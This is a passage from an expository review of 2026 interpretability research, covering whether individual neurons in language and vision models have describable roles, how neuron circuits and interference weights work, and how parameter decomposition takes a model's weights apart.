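Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts two other projects from 2023 that measured how interpretable single neurons are. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons from a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons, about 1.7%, counted as interpretable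 by the project's most generous measure, which required the explanation to capture more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

Low scores like these may occur because the neurons lack a simple meaning or because the explainer missed it. Both projects also used models that were small even at the time and judged neurons mainly by the text that activates them.

### Cammarata's rereading

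In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that he and most of the field had misread this evidence, and that neurons are suitable units for explaining a network.

If the network had stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination, but Cammarata reports that nothing does. He now regards the car circuit as ordinary generalisation, and to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the kind that *Zoom In* described. He believes the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. People can easily find something in common between two pictures after seeing them, so the explanation needs to predict something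 new. If it is right, other V-shaped objects should activate the neuron too.

The rereading removes an example of superposition, but it does not affect the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

Cammarata's main new experiment concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Superposition would not predict this, because the network was no larger than before.

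He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, rather than more unrelated things, as they should have if superposition were the cause. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had many for specific kinds of car. Most of the toy models could not have shown this, because their features were unrelated and no broader concept covered several of them.

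However, an image classifier is a favourable case. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and its last layer has 1,024 channels (the equivalent of neurons in this kind of network), so it could have about one channel per category. The smaller versions are therefore more informative. A language model has to deal with everything people write about, and nobody knows how many categories that involves.

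Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains to what he calls recursive generalisation: as training continues, a neuron starts responding to new inputs related to those it already detects. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too had expanded to related inputs.

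If he is right, the things that share a neuron are related, and a researcher who knows how the neuron developed can see why. That is much better for interpretability than arbitrary packing. But even an auditor who knows this history cannot tell from the neuron's firing alone whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself".

### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's estimate for language models counts "poles", which come from the gated MLPs in most current models. In these, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream:

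$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first factor is the gate. SiLU is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to zero when $z$ is very negative, so the neuron does almost nothing when its gate is closed. When the gate is open, the activation $a$ can be positive or negative, depending on $u\cdot h$. The neuron adds $a$ times its output vector $w$ to the residual stream, which moves the stream in the direction of $w$ when $a$ is positive (one pole) and in the opposite direction when $a$ is negative (the other pole).

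In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and little difference between mixture-of-experts models and others.

The figure is higher for poles than it would be for neurons, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles, so the remaining 2–4% still amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

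The percentage also depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump whose weak activations include MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. Whether "the Titanic and steam engines" is one job or two is a matter of judgement. Some apparent second jobs come from poor tools. The Titanic neuron often fires when "boat" is about to come next, but a tool that used only the preceding text did not reveal the connection. In the small samples he examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. Cammarata says the 90% figure is only a rough pointer, which he included because early reviewers wanted a number.

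### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. They list three ways neurons could have been useless as units: single neurons might have no identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs, or it might be impossible to describe them precisely enough to predict when they fire.

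To find out which activations matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, leaving the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen in each layer. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, this rise would lower the probability it gives to the correct next token by about 6% on average. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and these are also the ones the researchers could describe most precisely.

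They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more causal importance than the others. There were exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

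AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and further tests measured how much a model could predict from the description alone.

In the detection test, a judge model read the description and a passage of text and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison because random passages rarely have anything to do with Colorado, so even an overly broad description, such as "American states", might do almost as well. Accuracy on a balanced test can also mislead when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

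The simulation test is more demanding. A model uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token in passages where it is highly active. The researchers remove the neuron, measure the damage, then substitute the predicted activations and measure how much of the damage disappears. The predictions recovered 73% of what was recoverable. This is more informative than a correlation because mistakes count in proportion to their effect on the model. But a full explanation depends on how the model would behave if simulations replaced thousands of neurons together, since the errors might cancel out or compound.

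Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This may be the best evidence that the descriptions capture something real, because a description that only summarised the passages already seen would be unlikely to produce text that activates the neuron more strongly than they did.

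### What a neuron adds

Descriptions of neurons usually cover the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic two weeks after the Goodfire paper, also examines what neurons contribute to the output.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic. In both cases, however, it promotes the token "John", which its existing automated description does not mention.

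Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector $w$, so whatever activates the neuron, it adds a multiple of the same vector. If $w$ combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would have to add both every time. Shone and Dunlap found that two unrelated concepts contributed at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore have a consistent effect even when the inputs that activate it are confusing.

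Whether the John neuron has a single function depends on what it is used for. It provides a simple and complete explanation of why the model wrote "John", but as a detector of religious text it would give false alarms on discussions of passwords. The 1% figure is therefore consistent with the earlier findings about inputs, and it is more useful for explaining outputs than for using neurons as detectors.

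Shone and Dunlap answer two further objections to studying neurons. The first is that the same vector might mean different things in different layers, which would make a computation hard to follow through the model. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The second is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread out and still be readable, though there are more neurons to read. In a companion piece, they also use neurons to help auditors find hidden behaviours in models.

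### Circuits made of neurons

Labelling each neuron would be of little use if every behaviour involved most of the network. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, tested how few neurons could account for a simple behaviour, subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the neurons by estimated influence on this choice, left the top ones unchanged and fixed the others at their average activation.

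Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. The score for a circuit $C$ in the full model $M$ is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit working normally and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every neuron fixed. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. The researchers also reversed the test, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone, in which case the score should fall to 0. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and dictionary features did no better for the same number of units.

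Arora and colleagues identify two reasons why neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons. First, those studies used the MLP's output after the matrix $W_2$ to represent neurons. That output is back in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier studies used a less accurate way of estimating influence. Switching to a more accurate method, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed at their current values, closed the rest of the gap.

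They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the top answer when the researchers adjusted them. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

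These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their descriptions say, but weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, since it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group the neurons.

### How many neurons one token needs

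The sparsity figures from Goodfire all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 of which had no experts and used all their neurons on every token. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so a reader would have to consider more neurons in a larger model.

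| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For a single token, reading the labels of 286,000 neurons at one second each would take more than three days. The circuits of 200 neurons could be much smaller because Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only one choice between two verb forms, and fixing the other neurons at their averages kept whatever the test sentences had in common. Keeping the loss almost unchanged on ordinary text requires preserving the model's predictions about everything.

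Any single neuron may still be readable, but the numbers show that readable neurons are not enough to make a large model readable, at least to a person. Software could go through the labels much faster and concentrate on the neurons that matter for a particular question.

The same study found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on which neurons it includes. Besides the experts that the router chooses, that model has one shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same loss. Both shares are still small, though clearly larger than the 7.8% in the original test.

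Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are. A router sends each expert only certain tokens, so a neuron that would respond to many kinds of token never receives most of them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with ones made by a standard clustering algorithm, which sorts tokens by similarity. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This effect may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it receives. It also cannot explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no experts.

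### Objections to the larger claim

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* includes the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the 2023 probing study, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

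All three responded to the essay before Goodfire and Anthropic published their experiments in November. The evidence that neurons have describable roles is now stronger than "a hunch". Hilton's objection holds up better, because a label is only a small part of an explanation. The label "Fires for Colorado" doesn't explain how the model decides that a text is about Colorado, or what later layers do with that information. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

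The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that this research was originally meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so results on familiar text settle little. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The last would be especially useful, because no neuron could have a ready-made label for a pattern the experimenter has just invented.

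Vision models also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, neurons are a worse basis for explanation than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and lacks the improvements that made his retrained network readable. On that view, whether neurons are readable depends on the architecture, and each new design needs checking.

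Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Partly for this reason, it matters that the results from Transluce and Anthropic support the more modest claim, that many neurons have roles a person can identify, without relying on Goodfire's tests.

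### Where the compression might be

A network could have readable neurons in some parts and superposition in others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical well-trained transformer compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. She limits the claim to models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

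One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. The sizes support this, since the 2.3 million neurons in Llama-3.1-70B all communicate through a stream of 8,192 dimensions, or about 280 neurons per dimension. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The theoretical constructions of Hänni and colleagues do need extra layers for error correction. However, the one-layer network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim learned to share its neurons among many features, so training can find such solutions in some settings.

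Her remaining reason comes from parameter decomposition. When Braun and colleagues decomposed a language model, they found fewer MLP parts in use than neurons. If the model were computing many more functions than it had neurons, we would expect more parts than neurons. But the count comes from one small model and depends on the method finding all the parts.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, takes a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention. Evidence about neurons is of little help in understanding attention heads, which control what information moves from one part of a text to another.

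The 2026 results therefore weaken premise 2 the most. In current language models, a short description captures what many neurons do, at least when they fire strongly, so it is no longer safe to assume that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The results also weaken premise 1 for neurons, but it remains plausible for the residual stream. Premise 4 is also somewhat weaker, because working with neurons does not require a second network that might reconstruct the activations badly. However, the descriptions are still incomplete, since they recover 73% of the effect of a neuron's strong activations.

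Premise 3 is largely unaffected, because it concerns the connections between neurons. The John neuron has a clear effect on the output, but it receives input from the residual stream through the same few thousand weights whether the text is about passwords or the Gospels.

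## Entangled weights: circuits that share parameters

Even if every neuron had a correct label, the connections between neurons would be hard to read. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 fires for Colorado and one in layer 30 promotes city names. No single entry in the weight file shows whether the first affects the second. They are connected through the residual stream, and the strength of the connection depends on how much the first neuron's output vector overlaps with the second's input vector.

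### Virtual weights

If neuron $i$ adds the vector $w_i$ to the stream and neuron $j$ reads the stream with the vector $r_j$, the direct effect of $i$ on $j$ is proportional to $r_j\cdot w_i$, which is called a virtual weight. If the vectors $w_i$ are the columns of a matrix $W$ and the vectors $r_j$ are the rows of a matrix $R$, the product $V = RW$ contains all the virtual weights.

For a small example, take a stream with only two dimensions. Three neurons write to it, detecting French, computer code and chemistry. Three others read from it and promote "le", a closing bracket and "acid". The network needs three connections, one from each detector to its matching word or symbol. Suppose that training arrives at

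$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.6\\0&1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=W^\top,\qquad V=RW=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.6\\0&1&0.8\\0.6&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1s on the diagonal are the three useful connections. The 0.8 in the bottom row means that the code detector also promotes "acid", almost as strongly as the chemistry detector does. Code has nothing to do with acid, and the connection exists only because both neurons use the same two dimensions.

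Better vectors would not solve the problem. The ideal $V$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 3, but a matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2. The squared errors in $V$ must therefore add up to at least 1, and in the example they add up to 2. The network could reach the minimum by dropping chemistry, or by spacing the three directions evenly around a circle, which would weaken the useful connections and link every unrelated pair.

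Training cannot correct one virtual weight without changing others either. To reduce the 0.8, it has to change the output vector of the code neuron or the reading vector of the "acid" neuron, and each of those vectors also determines two other entries of $V$. The problem grows with the model. Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.6 trillion virtual weights between neurons in different layers, even if we count only one reading vector per neuron. That is nearly 40 times its number of parameters, so each parameter has to affect many connections.

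### An interference weight in a trained model

An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists only because components share a small space. In a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread note, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for such weights in a model small enough to measure thoroughly. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They left out the usual rescaling step, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They expected the MLP's neurons to be polysemantic, so they instead used 4,096 features from a transcoder, a learned dictionary that approximates what an MLP does to its input.

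They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, text positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through attention. The 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million virtual weights. Of these, 16.8 million connect an input token directly to an output token, and only 2.1 million parameters determine all 16.8 million.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in a capitalised paper title. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction, but none of them scores "E" highest. The direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

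The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight can only make predictions there worse. If training could have set each virtual weight individually, nothing in the training loss would have favored making this one large. Turner and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone demonstrated such a weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

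### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner and colleagues use two other measures. The effectiveness of a weight is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a direct connection of size $w$ to output token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, between the model with the weight and the model without it.

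The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can have almost no effect. If the other paths keep a token's probability at 0.0001, the factor is about 2,500 times smaller than at a probability of 0.5. At that probability, a weight five times as large would still be 100 times less effective. This is roughly what happens with "utions", whose effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

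The helpfulness of a weight is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove it. For the same kind of connection, removal changes the loss on one token by

$$\ln\!\left(1-p_j\,(1-e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so removing a weight that promotes a token which never comes next can only lower the loss.

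When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top group. "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters. Size is sometimes a good guide, though. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text are helpful ones that promote Chinese punctuation and the opening bytes of Chinese characters. A feature for the endings of French and other European words has large weights that promote Arabic script, and ranking its weights by effectiveness still leaves some harmful ones among the helpful ones.

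Another feature shows why reading weights one at a time can mislead, even when both ends of each connection have clear meanings. It fires on line breaks in repeated code declarations. Attention detects the surrounding code, and the weights that matter most are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from firing on spaces. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but information about position also reaches it through attention. The two contributions add up to a nearly constant value, so position has little effect on when the feature fires.

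### Most weights can go, but too many remain

If interference weights were the only obstacle, researchers could delete them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues tried removing virtual weights, starting with the least effective. The loss was 3.38 nats before any were removed. Removing 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, which corresponds to a drop of about 1% in the probability of the correct token, and removing 85% raised it by slightly less than 0.1 nats. When they kept only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, the loss rose considerably.

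The helpful weights are also numerous. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48% were helpful on average. That figure means little by itself, since weights with no real effect would appear helpful about half the time. When the researchers counted only statistically clear cases, tens of percent were still helpful, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model.

A more lenient test is to count the weights needed to preserve most of the total benefit. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of it and that 13.6% provide 99%. These shares are about 8 million and 45 million weights, both more than the 2.9 million parameters that the expansion was supposed to make readable. The estimates sum the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

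Harmful weights are a smaller problem than we might expect from their number. The total harm in the sample was about a thirteenth of the total benefit, and in every group of connections the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. We would expect this because training pushes strongly to correct large errors and only weakly to correct small ones.

Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining complexity to their choice of units. A model might sort tokens by language or part of speech and then apply a few simple rules to those groups. Each rule would become thousands of separate connections if written out token by token. If so, a model that looks dense in one set of units could look sparse in another. This conjecture is reasonable, but nobody has found the better units for this model.

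Evidence from a single tiny model is enough to establish that interference weights exist and can be large, but not how common they are in models with many layers. The "utions" example is especially convincing because it does not depend on a learned dictionary having found the right features. Longer training might have removed some of the interference weights, since the training loss was still falling when training stopped. However, the model's space is not unusually cramped, since it has 16 vocabulary tokens per dimension, about the same as Llama-3.1-70B.

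The evidence from a large model is weaker. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. The researchers suggested that these were interference weights but did not test this. The measures used on the tiny model require too much computation to apply to most connections in a frontier model.

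### Self-repair and editing

In larger networks, researchers have mostly studied entanglement by damaging or changing a component and observing the rest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this with a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly raised the score of the right answer and by how much that score fell when they ablated the layer.

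The two measures would agree if the layers worked independently, but the score often fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random, so its training had not exposed it to missing parts.

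Suppose a layer normally adds 2 points to the answer's score, and a later layer adds 1.5 points more than usual when the first is missing. Ablating the first layer would lower the score by only half a point, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. Ablation therefore measures how the damaged network behaves, which may differ from what the component does in the intact one.

Self-repair shows that a component's role depends on which other components are running. It does not prove that two circuits share weights, because the backup could have its own weights. Part of the effect may also come from the rescaling step. Removing a large contribution shortens the residual stream's vector, and rescaling then enlarges everything else.

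Attempts to edit facts provided another early warning. Researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. They added noise to the representation of "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", restored the clean activations at one layer, and measured how far the answer recovered. The layers with the largest recovery seemed to store the fact, and so seemed the natural place to edit it.

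Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained most of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result improved the prediction by a few percentage points at most. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

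One explanation is that the fact is spread over many layers. A less worrying one is that the edit adds a strong new signal that overrides the old one, which it can do at any layer whose output reaches the answer. The experiment therefore undermines the use of successful edits as proof of where a model stores something, but it doesn't show how entangled the storage is.

### The same picture from two different networks

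In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised networks, even when the outputs are excellent. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A fractured representation stores one piece of information, such as the symmetry of a face, as separate copies that do not share machinery. An entangled representation mixes things that should be independent, so changing one disturbs the others.

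Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software produced mutated versions for the next round. For pictures including a skull and a butterfly, the researchers rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered network. They then trained another network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same picture.

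The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but responded very differently to changes in their weights. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network could open the mouth or close an eye without altering the rest of the skull, whereas changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. The evolved network's hidden neurons also produced simple, often symmetrical patterns, while those of the trained network produced irregular patches.

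The demonstration is weak evidence about language models. A network that only has to reproduce one picture gains nothing from encoding the general rule that faces are symmetrical, whereas a language model has to handle new text and can save capacity by reusing what it has learned. The evolved networks also have an unusual history, because people guided them through a long series of simpler pictures. The comparison covers only a few pictures and relies largely on visual judgement.

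The researchers varied individual weights, which are not necessarily the right units to study in a trained network. A mechanism could be spread across many weights that it shares with other mechanisms. Changing any one of those weights would then damage several mechanisms, even though some combined change would affect only one. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such combinations.

### Taking the weights apart

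The idea is easiest to see in a matrix with four entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each part on the right-hand side has rank one, so it reads the input along one direction and writes its result along one direction. The 4 in the corner is the sum of 1 from the first part and 3 from the second, so it belongs to neither alone. Suppose the layer receives only the inputs $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. On $(1,-1)$, the second part reads $1-1=0$ and outputs zero. On $(0,1)$, the first part reads 0 and also outputs zero. Only one part is therefore active on each input, although the two parts share entries of the matrix.

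The same matrix has infinitely many other decompositions. We could give each column its own part, but the input $(1,-1)$ would then need both parts. The decomposition above is preferable for this data because it explains each input with fewer parts.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this preference into a training method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It looks for parts that add up to the original weights. As few parts as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. APD estimates how much each part contributes to an output, then trains the highest-ranking parts to reproduce the network's behaviour without the others.

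The method largely worked on toy networks with known mechanisms. In a model of superposition, for example, it recovered the weights for individual features. The Alignment Forum summary, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, reports that this took a lot of tuning and that some parts still mixed several mechanisms, probably because the method kept a fixed number of parts at a time. It describes the prototype as too sensitive to its settings for language models. APD also required a lot of computation, because every part was as large as the whole network.

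*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) addressed these problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, which take far less memory. A separate network learns to predict which parts each input needs, and training randomly weakens or removes the others to check that the output stays the same. The method needed fewer computing resources and was more robust, but researchers had tested it mainly on toy models.

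### Decomposing a language model

In 2026, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts plus a small remainder. The helper network gives part $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then runs the model with altered weights:

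$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction a part reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and $m_c$ is how much of the part remains. A part with importance 1 stays in full whatever $r_c$ is, while $r_c$ can weaken a part with importance 0 by any amount or remove it completely. The model's output should hardly change in either case.

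Some of the values $r_c$ are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible. The optimiser is the main addition to the earlier method, since random removals would rarely produce the worst combinations. A further penalty discourages parts that are necessary for many inputs, because a single rank-one part could otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms.

Unimportant parts must be removable in any combination because a test that only removed them together would wrongly count parts that cancel out as unimportant. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the data by using a separate part for each training example, because those parts would interfere with one another when the test switched several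 of them on.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed the 28 million that are outside the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. It could use up to 38,912 parts and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Raising that limit did not increase the number used, whereas learned dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones as they grow.

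Some of the clearest results concern attention. Braun and colleagues studied a model with a head that mostly attends to the previous token. They found that this behaviour comes from the interaction of one query part and one key part, each spread across several heads. Removing that interaction weakened attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong or moderate. The same query part also works with a different key part to find earlier punctuation and line breaks. The previous-token behaviour therefore involves several heads that also serve other behaviours, and it is simpler to describe in terms of these query and key parts than in terms of heads.

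The researchers also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One pathway carries the information that the princess is female, and another detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". The full circuit has 150 parts. The circuit for the matching sentence about a prince uses 95 of these parts at the same positions, but not the ones that carry the female attribute. Different circuits therefore still share parts after decomposition, but a person can now often describe what the shared parts do.

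A much smaller circuit of six parts also predicts "her", giving it a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.59 in the original model. But when the optimiser chooses which other parts to restore, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out much of the computation that normally influences it.

### How good the decomposition is

The original model has a loss of 2.71, and all of VPD's parts together almost match it, with a loss of 2.72. With only the parts that VPD identifies as important, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training, so explanations that use only these parts miss most of what it learned afterwards.

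The optimiser can still break the decomposition by removing only parts that the method had labelled as at least partly unimportant. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the predictions differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats. The divergence rises to 25 nats after 160 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions no longer resemble the original model's.

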